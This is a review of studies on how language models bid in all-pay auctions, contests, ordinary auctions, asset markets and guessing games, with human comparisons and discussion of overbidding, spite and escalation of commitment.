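Language models have bid in a few all-pay auctions. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) simulated some with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, as a supplement to a study of ordinary auctions. Their main conclusions are about the ordinary auctions. They also note a problem with the benchmark for all-pay auctions. When bidders value the prize differently and can bid only in whole units, there is no equilibrium in which they all use the same fixed rule to turn a value into a bid, so the standard formulas for continuous bids are only an approximation.

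The company atypica.AI publishes average bids from an online demonstration in which four to ten AI characters bid for a prize of 100, but these averages are too poorly documented to count as evidence. Its *Model Performance Leaderboard* gives average all-pay bids of 29.6 for Claude Haiku, 26.2 for Gemini Flash and 34.4 for GPT Mini, without version numbers, and its *Game Theory Lab* page lists no recorded sessions of the all-pay auction. The models also played characters with invented jobs and personalities. With n players the average equilibrium bid is 100/n, which is 25 for four players and 10 for ten, so all three models would be overbidding if these averages were accurate.

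In Huh and Mohapatra's *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), two agents fought a war of attrition over a prize of 5. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that Google released in March 2025. Staying in cost each agent 2 in the first period and half as much in each period after that. If neither had surrendered by period 30, neither won the prize and both lost what they had spent. A notable share of games ended with both agents surrendering, often near the time limit. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the model further on the game, no games ended with both surrendering.

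The experiment's design could explain early results that look like stubbornness. Each agent's total costs stay below 4, so the winner of the prize of 5 always makes a profit, even though the two agents together have spent 6 by the second period. By the tenth period, staying in costs only 0.004, so even a small chance of winning makes it worth holding out. The software also treated an invalid answer as a decision to continue, so formatting errors could prolong a fight. Huh and Mohapatra told the agents to aim for an equilibrium, not to earn as much as possible.

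An even older trial of the dollar auction is now mainly of historical interest because its model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is more than three years old. For *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, a report from a weekend-style research competition in October 2023, Broadley and Huang ran 50 auctions between pairs of agents that could talk to each other and raised the bid in steps of 5 cents. Twenty auctions never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking without bidding. In the other 30, bids rarely went above a dollar, even though the prompt stated that each agent's main objective was to win.

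The prompts made a large difference in the few games Broadley and Huang played while preparing the experiment. When they told agents to calculate their possible gains and losses first, three of four auctions never started because an agent refused to bid, and the fourth ended at 30 cents. In earlier conversations where a person played the opponent, ChatGPT repeatedly bid up to a dollar, stopped and lost the dollar. Escalation of commitment, which means continuing because of what one has already spent, would have led it to bid more. In a more recent test outside contests, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also found no escalation of commitment in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model from August 2025.

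### Agents trained on people's bids

The evidence is much better for a different kind of artificial agent. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a live all-pay auction with 1,395 people in 1,033 pairs. In 362 pairs, both players were people. In the rest, one person played against a small neural network trained on human bids, not a language model. The network received numbers describing the game, such as the current bid and the round, and output a choice to continue or concede and a time to wait before acting.

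The prize was 100 points. A click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far, and either player could click at any time, even when already ahead. The round ended when the player behind conceded or did nothing for ten seconds. Both players then paid their final bids, and the higher bidder took the prize. This is a two-player form of the dollar auction. Each pair played 30 rounds.

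Ferraz and Houf separated the effect of the opponent from the effect of its description by presenting each type of opponent under several descriptions. Some participants were told only that they would face "an opponent". Others were told that they would face a human, an AI, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally, or that their opponent was equally likely to be either of two types. Every description was true, so participants who were told they would face a human always did.

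The main outcome was the price (the higher of the two final bids), averaged over each pair's 30 rounds. With no description and a human opponent, the median price was 56.2 points. The table shows how it changed across conditions.

| Condition | Change in median price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
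| Told that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | Not significant |
| Told that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | Not significant |
| Faced the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Faced the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

Describing the opponent differently could therefore change the price about as much as changing the opponent, even though many participants seem not to have believed the description. After the last round, 61% of those who had been told for certain that they faced a human guessed that they had faced an AI, though they may have believed the description while they were bidding. Ferraz and Houf assigned the descriptions by session, not to each participant at random, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed to the effects of the descriptions.

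The median price across the experiment was 50, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the value of the prize, and 3.8% averaged at least twice that value. The payment rules may have encouraged this escalation. A prize was worth only 20 pence, and players who finished with a negative balance received no bonus but owed nothing, so someone already deep in debt could keep bidding without losing more money. These prices also cannot be converted into an overbidding rate, because Ferraz and Houf know of no calculated equilibrium for this repeated auction.

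The median price in round one was about 75 in pairs with an agent and 47 in pairs of people, but by the third or fourth round it was lower with an agent and stayed lower. Yet both players finished with a profit in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Some human pairs tacitly took turns winning at low prices, but pairs with an agent seldom did anything similar. If two players alternate and the winner pays only 5 points each time, both finish 30 rounds with 1,425 points.

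The way Ferraz and Houf trained the agents helps explain why. Both agents learned from about 104,000 actions by 206 pairs of people. The imitating agent learned to predict what a typical person would do. The optimising agent gave more weight to actions that led to above-average earnings in the round, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitating agent. Both players finished with a profit in only 28 of the pairs, so the agents saw few examples of successful cooperation. The optimising agent's training also scored each decision only on that round's result, so a concession got no credit for later rounds it might make cheaper.

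The optimising agent earned an average of 171 points over 30 rounds, while the imitating agent lost an average of 12. But their median results were losses of 85 and 102 points respectively, so in a typical session both did worse than a player who never bid, who would have finished on zero. All the training data also came from people who had been told they faced a human, which is the description that raised prices.

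These results show how an agent trained on records of human conflict can learn to bid as people usually do and miss the rare truces that would have left both sides better off. They don't show that language models will do the same. A language model learns from far more varied text, including explanations of how to cooperate, and an instruction can change its behaviour without further training. The risk seems greater for a model that a company trains further on records of its own bidding or negotiations, if few of those records show both sides doing well.

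### Raising one's own leading bid

The typical participant in this auction made a little over half of their contribution to the price by raising their own bid when it was already the highest, so much of the spending was not a reaction to the opponent. The descriptions of the opponent seem to have affected spending through these raises. People told that the opponent was or might be human made about 0.6 more of them per round, and those told it was an optimising AI made 0.7 fewer. Neither group clearly changed how often it responded when behind. Ferraz and Houf had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

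Raising one's own bid can make sense if it discourages the opponent. It was the only way to win a round against the agents, which never conceded when one step behind. But the extra points were wasted when the opponent would have conceded anyway.

Some language models do something similar in *Cattle Trade*, a test based on a card game. Four players compete to complete sets of four matching animals, buying cards at auction and from each other. Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games with seven language models and three simple programs that follow fixed rules. Each model was told to play optimally and maximise its expected score. The table lists the players from highest to lowest skill rating.

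| Player | Share of bids that raised the player's own lead | Median score per coin spent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 1.77 |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 59% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7% | 1.46 |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 67% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 75% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 75% | 0.74 |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 60% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 0.69 |
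| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 79% | 0.23 |

The models were relatively cheap, and Müller and Müller ran them with little reasoning. All are now at least seven months old, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite dates from mid-2025. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds of an auction where nobody else was bidding.

The auction rules make some of these raises reasonable, even though the model is outbidding itself. Bidders bid at the same time, and the auction ends only when they all pass in the same round, so a leader who expects a rival to bid may raise first. The three programs raised their own leads in at least about 60% of their bids, and two of them outranked most of the language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised its own lead and still finished near the bottom. Müller and Müller acknowledge that they can't tell a mistake from a deliberate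 attempt to secure a card, though 49 rounds without a competitor are hard to justify as strategy.

The payment rules also differ from those of a contest, where every player loses their bid. In these auctions, only the winner pays, and the coins go to the player selling the card, who can instead keep it by paying the highest bid to the bidder. Bidding too much therefore makes a rival richer. Coins also don't count toward the final score, so players lose nothing by spending them all before the end unless they have a better use for them.

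Another part of the game looks more like an all-pay auction, except that the two players swap their offers. A player can challenge another for an animal by making a hidden offer, and the other can reply with a hidden counter-offer. Whoever offers more wins the animal. If one offers 100 coins and the other 60, the winner ends up 40 coins poorer and the loser 40 coins richer. In an all-pay auction, the loser would be 60 coins poorer.

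Müller and Müller report overbidding, by which they mean bidding more coins than one has, a failure to keep track of a budget. The programs never did this, and the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did it in 1.2% of auctions. The same model's very low score per coin is better evidence of wasteful spending. It paid 1,193 coins for each completed set, while the strongest players paid 600 to 750. But a low return can come from buying the wrong cards as well as from overpaying for the right ones. The test also can't show whether the models waste more than human players, because no people took part.

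### Dividing a fixed budget

People and language models have competed directly in Colonel Blotto. *Not Yet* describes a version in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every strategy played every other once. The organisers held one tournament with 205 human strategies, one that added a few from language models, and one with 207 from people and 207 from language models.

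People took the top ten places in every tournament. In the last one, they averaged 4.63 states per match, and the models averaged 4.37. The best human strategies typically concentrated on about five states and sent a few trips to each of the others, which was enough to win any state the opponent had abandoned. The models chose obvious numbers more often. About 27% of their strategies were close to an equal split of 11 trips per state, compared with 7% of people's.

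Scores varied widely between models. Each match awards one point, so the 414 strategies in the last tournament shared 85,491 points. Subtracting the models' published scores leaves people with an average of about 238 points each, compared with 175 for the models. Four models clearly did better than the average person: Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and OpenAI's o3 (268). Qwen3-Max (238) was about level with the average person. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B (67) pulled the models' average down. The top four models had only 36 entries in total, compared with 207 from people, so their absence from the top ten is weak evidence that the best people were better. All four date from 2025 and are now more than a year old.

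None of this measures overbidding, because a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, however many trips a player uses. An extra trip can help and never hurts, so players have the same reason to use all 100 whether they care only about the payoff, love winning or want to hurt the opponent. The organisers rejected strategies that used more than 100 trips, including some from people and some from models, but those players broke a rule and did not give up any payoff to win.

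If the rules were changed so that a win was worth 100 pence and each unused trip one penny, the number of trips would show how much each player was willing to give up for a better chance of winning. A player who made no trips would keep 100 pence, while a player who made all 100 would have to be certain of winning to do as well.

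## Do language models miscalculate bids as people do?

Error is the best-supported cause of human overbidding, so a model that calculates its bids accurately should overbid less than people do. Few experiments put models in contests, so most of the evidence about their accuracy comes from ordinary auctions, asset markets and guessing games. In each, theory predicts how rational players would behave, and researchers can compare the models' results with existing results from people.

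### Errors in ordinary auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in seven kinds of auction. They had three copies of the same model compete in each auction and prompted each copy to maximise its expected profit.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding the item's full value leaves no profit, so bidders should bid less. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, each bidder bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best bid is the full value whatever the others do.

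Those rules apply when bidders know what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder often has the most optimistic estimate and so tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

The table shows the average error, in either direction, as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends.

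| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

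The other three formats were second-price auctions in which the bidders' values were partly related. One used sealed bids and two used a rising price.

GPT-5 mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the equilibrium amount when it knew the item's value. In the first-price auction, the other three large models made errors about as large as people's. This comparison is rough because Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human figures from published summaries, and the people in the first-price experiments faced four or nine rivals instead of two.

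All five models had a worse winner's curse in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. Even GPT-5 mini made large errors in these auctions. Most of the common-value figures, however, come from only about 30 bids per model. To avoid the curse, a bidder has to work out what winning would reveal about everyone else's estimates. A standard laboratory contest doesn't require this because the players know what the prize is worth, but a research race or a lobbying campaign might.

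*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also found a winner's curse in common-value auctions. When their estimates were high, ChatGPT and DeepSeek bid somewhat below them, but still too aggressively. The study is about competition between people and AI, but it simulated the human bidders with software, so it doesn't show how the models perform against real people.

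Newer models have since replaced all five that Shah and colleagues tested. GPT-5 mini, the most recent, dates from August 2025.

### The same habit can cause overbidding or underbidding

The three large models without extended reasoning nearly always erred by bidding too high in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too low, whereas people mostly bid too high. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid in both.

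Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, provide a likely explanation. They asked each model to write a short plan before it bid. GPT-4o usually planned to bid a little below its value, whichever payment rule applied:

| The winner pays | Equilibrium bid with three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Their own bid | 67% of value | 82% of value |
| The second-highest bid | 100% of value | 88% of value |
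| The third-highest bid | 200% of value | 88% of value |

GPT-4o therefore overbid in the first-price auction and underbid in the other two without changing its behaviour much.

In a lottery contest between four players for 120 francs, the equilibrium bid is 22.5 francs, or about 19% of the prize. A model that bid 85% of the prize, following its usual pattern, would bid 102 francs. Even Llama 3 8B, which mostly bid too low in both private-value auctions in the table, might overbid in a contest. In the second-price auction, it bid roughly half of what the item was worth to it, and half the prize would be 60 francs. Nobody has tested whether these bidding patterns carry over to contests.

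If language models miscalculate bids as people do, the mistakes would cost them much more in the contest than in a first-price auction. Someone who bids less than an item is worth can't lose money in a first-price auction, because losers pay nothing. In the contest, losers also pay their bids, so four players who each bid half the prize lose 30 francs each on average.

Auctions in which only the winner pays are indirect evidence about contests for other reasons too. The highest bid wins for certain, so a bidder doesn't have to weigh the cost of bidding more against a gradual improvement in the odds, as a player in a contest does. A cautious bidder in a first-price auction may also bid more to make winning more likely, while a cautious player in a contest has a reason to risk less. The size of a model's error in an auction therefore can't predict the size of its error in a contest, but auctions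 do show whether a model works out what the rules imply or relies on a habit.

### Changing how the auction is presented

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a simpler auction would reduce errors. They ran second-price auctions with values from $0 to $49, using four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B). With sealed bids, the models bid $0.50 to $5.30 too little on average. When the price instead rose in steps and each model only had to stay in or leave, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20.

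They also kept the sealed bids and added different advice to the prompt:

| Added advice | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid affects whether the bidder wins, not the price | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
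| A question about what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Explaining the payment rule helped, but asking for more reasoning about the worst case made no clear difference. These results are tentative because the effects in the first, second and fourth rows were not significant in a stricter test that treated each of the four models as a single observation.

A contest prompt could similarly spell out that players pay their bids even when they lose. It is harder to predict whether a question about rivals would also make bids worse in a contest. Thinking about rivals is a distraction in a second-price auction, where the best bid doesn't depend on them, but a player in a contest needs to consider them.

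Newer models made almost no errors to correct, with an average error of 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, the average error rose from zero to $8.70 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12 cents to $2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly treated the auction as a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format.

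The same confusion would lead a model to overbid in a contest. The equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the bidder's value in a first-price auction of this kind, but (n − 1)/n² of the prize in a lottery contest. A model that used the auction formula in a lottery contest would bid n times too much, or 90 francs instead of 22.5 in the four-player example. Even a strong model could therefore overbid badly if an unusual description led it to solve the wrong game.

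### Prices in asset markets

In asset-market experiments, people often pay far more for a share than its dividends justify, and the price later crashes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran one of these experiments with six models and compared the results with 19 markets of human traders. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a period, while cash earned 5% interest. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and traders received that amount for each share at the end.

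The average price in the human markets typically differed from 14 by about 21. In markets made up entirely of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical gap was less than 1. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles, but even GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, had a typical gap of only about 5. All six models tested are now obsolete.

Later work shows that not all models are this accurate. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a similar market with 14 models and found that prices on average rose above 14 and then fell back. The typical gap was almost zero for DeepSeek V3 but about 11 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, priced the share almost perfectly.

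Ouyang and Sui also found that models were more likely to sell a share when its price was above what they had paid. The purchase price shouldn't affect that decision, because the money is already spent. Players in a dollar auction would make a similar mistake if they let their earlier bids influence whether to continue.

More reasoning doesn't always bring prices closer to the correct value. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of six agents predicted the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset was worth 60, but higher predictions pushed up the market price. People had produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Of the 15 models tested, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. Five others, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, produced bubbles in at least some runs. The remaining seven didn't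 produce bubbles, but most of their agents made biased predictions.

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, produced price bubbles with reasoning switched on but not with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can project a rising trend but don't identify the asset's value.

They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. The single agent first predicted 60, then switched to following the trend. This was sensible because agents earned money by predicting the actual price, which the other five were pushing up. Errors can spread in such a market because agents earn more by copying them. But in a lottery contest, the best reply to rivals who overbid is to bid less, so a capable model should partly offset their overbidding.

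### Misjudging rivals

A player has to predict the other bids to find the best reply. The game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess tests this skill, because the equilibrium guess of zero does poorly against people.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) asked five models to play against various groups of people described in the prompt. In one scenario, the opponents were 17 undergraduates. Students in the original experiment had guessed 36.7 on average, and two thirds of that is 24.5.

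| Player | Average guess |
|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 |

All five models guessed lower than the students. The two GPT-4o models came close to the winning number, but the others guessed too low because they overestimated how many steps of reasoning the students used. Smaller models, versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters, guessed too high, between 39 and 53.

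The models also missed a simpler solution to the two-player games. The lower number always wins, so zero can never lose, but none of the 500 answers included this reasoning. However, the prompt didn't mention a prize, and newer models have replaced all five models tested.

More recent models still have difficulty anticipating other players. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best won only 17% of their guessing-game sessions. Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 95.6% of questions correctly in an economics test, so doing well on theory questions isn't enough to win.

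A model that expects people to be more rational than they are could waste money in a contest without bidding above equilibrium. Suppose it faces three people in the contest for 120 francs and bids the equilibrium amount of 22.5. If each person bids 38.7, 72% above equilibrium, the model loses 3 francs on average. It would do best to bid only about 2 francs.

People can misjudge models as well. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person guessing game for money. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2. Those who chose zero often said that they expected the models to reason well. Both models, which are now far out of date, had actually chosen 50. The students lost no money by their mistake, because any number below 50 would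 have won.

### Learning from one round to the next

People who overbid in contests improve slowly, if at all. In a June 2026 paper, Teo describes language models as players of fixed reasoning depth, which suggests that the models may not improve either.

Teo's models played the guessing game only once, so the evidence that models don't learn across rounds comes from the public goods game. When the prompt stated the others' average contribution, the largest model gave more when that average was higher, to about the same degree as people do. Even when told it was playing the last round, though, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting.

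Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are now old and small. Teo accepts that stronger models may be able to reason backwards from the final round, as some did in Affonso's experiments.

Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when bidders saw the outcomes of earlier sealed-bid auctions, but *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports that feedback reduced the winner's curse. The agents that abandoned a prediction of 60 in the asset market also changed their strategy in response to results. Some small, older models may reason to a fixed depth, but not all models do.

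### A prediction for contests

These results suggest that a strong reasoning model would bid close to the equilibrium in an ordinary lottery contest if it has clear rules, time to reason and an instruction to maximise its money. A weaker model, or one that has to answer quickly, might use a rule of thumb such as bidding half the prize. If such a model overbids because of the kind of error that quantal response equilibrium describes, its overbidding should also increase with a larger endowment or more players.

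Size alone may matter less than reasoning. GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, but it bid far more accurately than GPT-4o in private-value auctions. It is also newer than GPT-4o, so better training could explain some of the improvement. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner test, and in the asset market Qwen3-14B did worse with reasoning on.

A contest experiment could compare how several models bid when they answer immediately and when they reason first. If a model overbids only when it answers immediately, miscalculation is the likely cause. If it still overbids after correctly working out the most profitable bid, it may be treating victory as worth more than the prize.

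## Do language models act as if winning, or a rival's loss, were worth paying for?

A model that calculates correctly can still overbid if it treats winning, or a rival's loss, as valuable in itself. A model that regularly gives up its own points to finish ahead behaves like a player with joy of winning or spite, and the same formulas predict its bids whether or not it feels anything.

The most direct test of joy of winning is a contest whose prize is worth nothing. Nobody seems to have run one on a language model, so the evidence comes from games about dividing points or money and from investment decisions.

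### Paying to hold back a rival

The closest thing to a test of spite is an experiment by Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*. Eight models chose between options that gave points to themselves and to a rival model. After its first choice, each model learned whether it was ahead or behind, and by a little or a lot, and could change its mind. It then learned which option the rival had supposedly picked and could change again. There were three payoff tables, with 896 conversations for each. The model's own points come first:

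| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

A player who cares only about its own points always takes A. In the "increasing gap" table, a player who switches from A (5, 7) to B (4, 1) gives up 1 point and the rival loses 6, so the player gives up only about 0.17 points for each point the rival loses. Switching from B to C means giving up 2 more points to take away 3, or 0.67 points for each point the rival loses.

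The payoffs in this table can be used to predict bids. A player who subtracts a fraction r of the rival's payoff from its own prefers A if r is below 1/6 and B if r is between 1/6 and 2/3. In a lottery contest, this spite produces an overbidding rate equal to r.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the "constant gap" table, where B requires an r between 0.2 and 1, and kept choosing it in the "increasing gap" table. If spite alone explained these choices, their r would be between 0.2 and 0.67, and they would overbid by 20% to 67% in a contest. The median overbid for people in two-player contests, 51%, is within that range.

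In all three tables, A is the only option that leaves the model behind its rival, so a model might choose B without spite, because it dislikes being behind. GPT-5 mini gave this explanation for choosing B in one conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defended B partly on the grounds that both models gain from it, although both gain more from A.

The other models varied:

- Llama 4 Maverick was the most willing to pay. In the "increasing gap" table it moved to options that cost the rival heavily, even at a loss to itself.
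- Qwen3-30B, in one conversation, switched from A to C after a hostile move by the rival. It gave up 4 points to cost the rival 8.
- GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched between options, weighing their own points against their lead.
- Grok 3 Mini put its own points first.
- Mistral Small 3.2 appealed to fairness, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues call it the most cooperative.

The label for Mistral is puzzling because the paper also reports that Mistral reliably chose B in the "constant gap" table, as Claude and DeepSeek did. The paper's scores depend only on choices, so three models that always chose B would have identical scores. Either Mistral sometimes chose something else or the label reflects how it explained its choices.

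The three scores, which run from 0 to 1 and measure the model's own points, its lead over the rival and the rival's lost points, are easy to misread. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call the score for own points "self-first" and treat a high value as self-interest, but the formula gives 0 to a player who takes as many points as possible and 1 to a player who takes as few as possible. Llama 4 Maverick's high score therefore means it gave up points, which fits spite better than selfishness. The score for the rival's lost points also depends on the table. Option B scores 0.42 with the "constant gap", 0.46 with the "increasing gap" and 0.62 with the "decreasing gap", so a model can appear to become more hostile without changing its choice.

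The instructions may have caused much of the behaviour. Every version described a 100-point evaluation and a competing model. A model that interprets the goal as staying ahead is following instructions when it picks B. The rival's move was also only a line in the prompt. A model that hurts a rival after a hostile move may be retaliating. Some choices look like mistakes. DeepSeek once justified option D by wrongly saying that scores of −3 for itself and −4 for the rival would leave the rival a point ahead.

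Retaliation need not be spiteful, since a model could pay to punish an unfair player without wishing to harm a rival who has done nothing wrong. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a player watches someone divide 30 points with a third party and can spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The paper reports that language models put emotion before cost when enforcing fairness this way.

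Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models four questionnaires adapted from psychologists' questionnaires for people. In one, the models rated from 1 to 7 how well envious statements described them, such as that they could hardly stand a named rival being cleverer. The averages ranged from 4.73 to 6.73. Gemini 2.0 Flash called being surpassed "infuriating", yet it gave itself the most modest ratings of any model in another questionnaire. The models gave up nothing by answering this way, and the statements invite a jealous reply. The answers show that models can write the way envious people do, but not how much they would pay to win or to make a rival lose.

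### Little sign of spite without a competitive prompt

More recent models seem indifferent to the gap between players' payoffs when nobody tells them to compete. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, three open models with about 30 billion parameters each. The models played three games in which private and common interests conflict, against a scripted partner whose rule they had been given. They also took 15 tests with direct questions about dividing money or supporting an environmental cause.

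Abels and colleagues then estimated what each model valued. Leaving out the environmental part, a model with payoff X and a partner with payoff Y has the utility

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y|

where m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner, and q is the dislike of a gap between the two. The estimation allows for errors in much the same way as quantal response equilibrium, so it does not automatically count a mistake as a preference.

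When given no instructions about what to value, the models looked generous in the direct tests, where a was about one half. In the games, a was close to zero, so they played almost entirely for themselves. The estimated q was close to zero in both. A model's choices about sharing money may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would bid.

These estimates can't rule out spite. A spiteful player has a negative a, but the method restricts a to between 0 and 1, so such a player could appear merely selfish. The gap term only partly makes up for this because it treats being ahead and being behind alike. Strong spite would probably still have affected q, at least when the model was ahead.

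One older result is evidence against spite. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated aversion to being ahead of or behind another player in Gemma, Google's family of open models. People are usually more averse to being behind, but the estimates for Gemma showed more aversion to being ahead, equivalent to a penalty of about 54 cents for each dollar of advantage. In a two-player lottery contest, a player with this penalty and no aversion to being behind would bid about 37% less than the Nash equilibrium, because the penalty would make winning worth less.

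### Models that give too much away

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A proposer who cares only about money, and expects the same of the other player, would offer almost nothing, but people typically offer a little over 40% of the sum. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the game with six models and sums from $10 to $10,000.

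| Model | Average share offered | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Two of the models offered more than half on average, the opposite of what spite would produce. Offers also varied widely between prompts, and who the model is acting for can matter more than any fixed preference. Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 92% of $10 when it played another AI on its own behalf, but advised a human user in the same position to offer only about 20%.

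When the models played another AI on their own behalf, this generosity cost them between 8% (GPT-5 mini) and 96% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the most they could have earned. But GPT-5 mini's estimated loss of about 60% against people comes mostly from offers that were too low, because Araujo and Uhlig assume that people refuse anything below 25%.

Many of the high offers seem to have been meant to avoid refusal rather than to be generous. In their explanations, the models often treated refusal as the main danger. Mistral 7B, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to make sure of getting something. Overbidding in a contest is similar, because the player pays more for a better chance of winning than that chance is worth. A model that gives away most of the money to secure a deal might therefore also bid too much for a prize. Nobody has compared the two behaviours in the same model,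 and the six models tested here are small or old. GPT-5 mini, the most recent, behaved most like a player who cares only about money.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment could also keep a model bidding, especially in a dollar auction. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested for it in 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. They adapted a classic experiment in which people invest in one of two divisions of a company, learn how it did and then invest again. In the original experiment, people invested the most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

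| The model's situation | What it did |
|---|---|
| Its own earlier choice is failing | Gave that division $4.65 million of $20 million |
| A predecessor's choice is failing | Gave that division $5.18 million of $20 million |
| It advises an executive who wants to put more into a failing division | Supported the plan in none of 500 trials |
| It decides with another agent, and one of them has the final say | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
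| It decides with another agent as an equal | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| It plays an executive whose career and finances depend on a failing division | Gave that division 69% of $50 million on average |

Acting alone, the model did the reverse of what people do, giving about $14 million to a division that had done well and less than $5 million to a failing one it had chosen itself. Its advice is harder to interpret. It never supported an executive's proposal to put more money into a failing division, but it supported moving money out of one in only 12.6% of trials.

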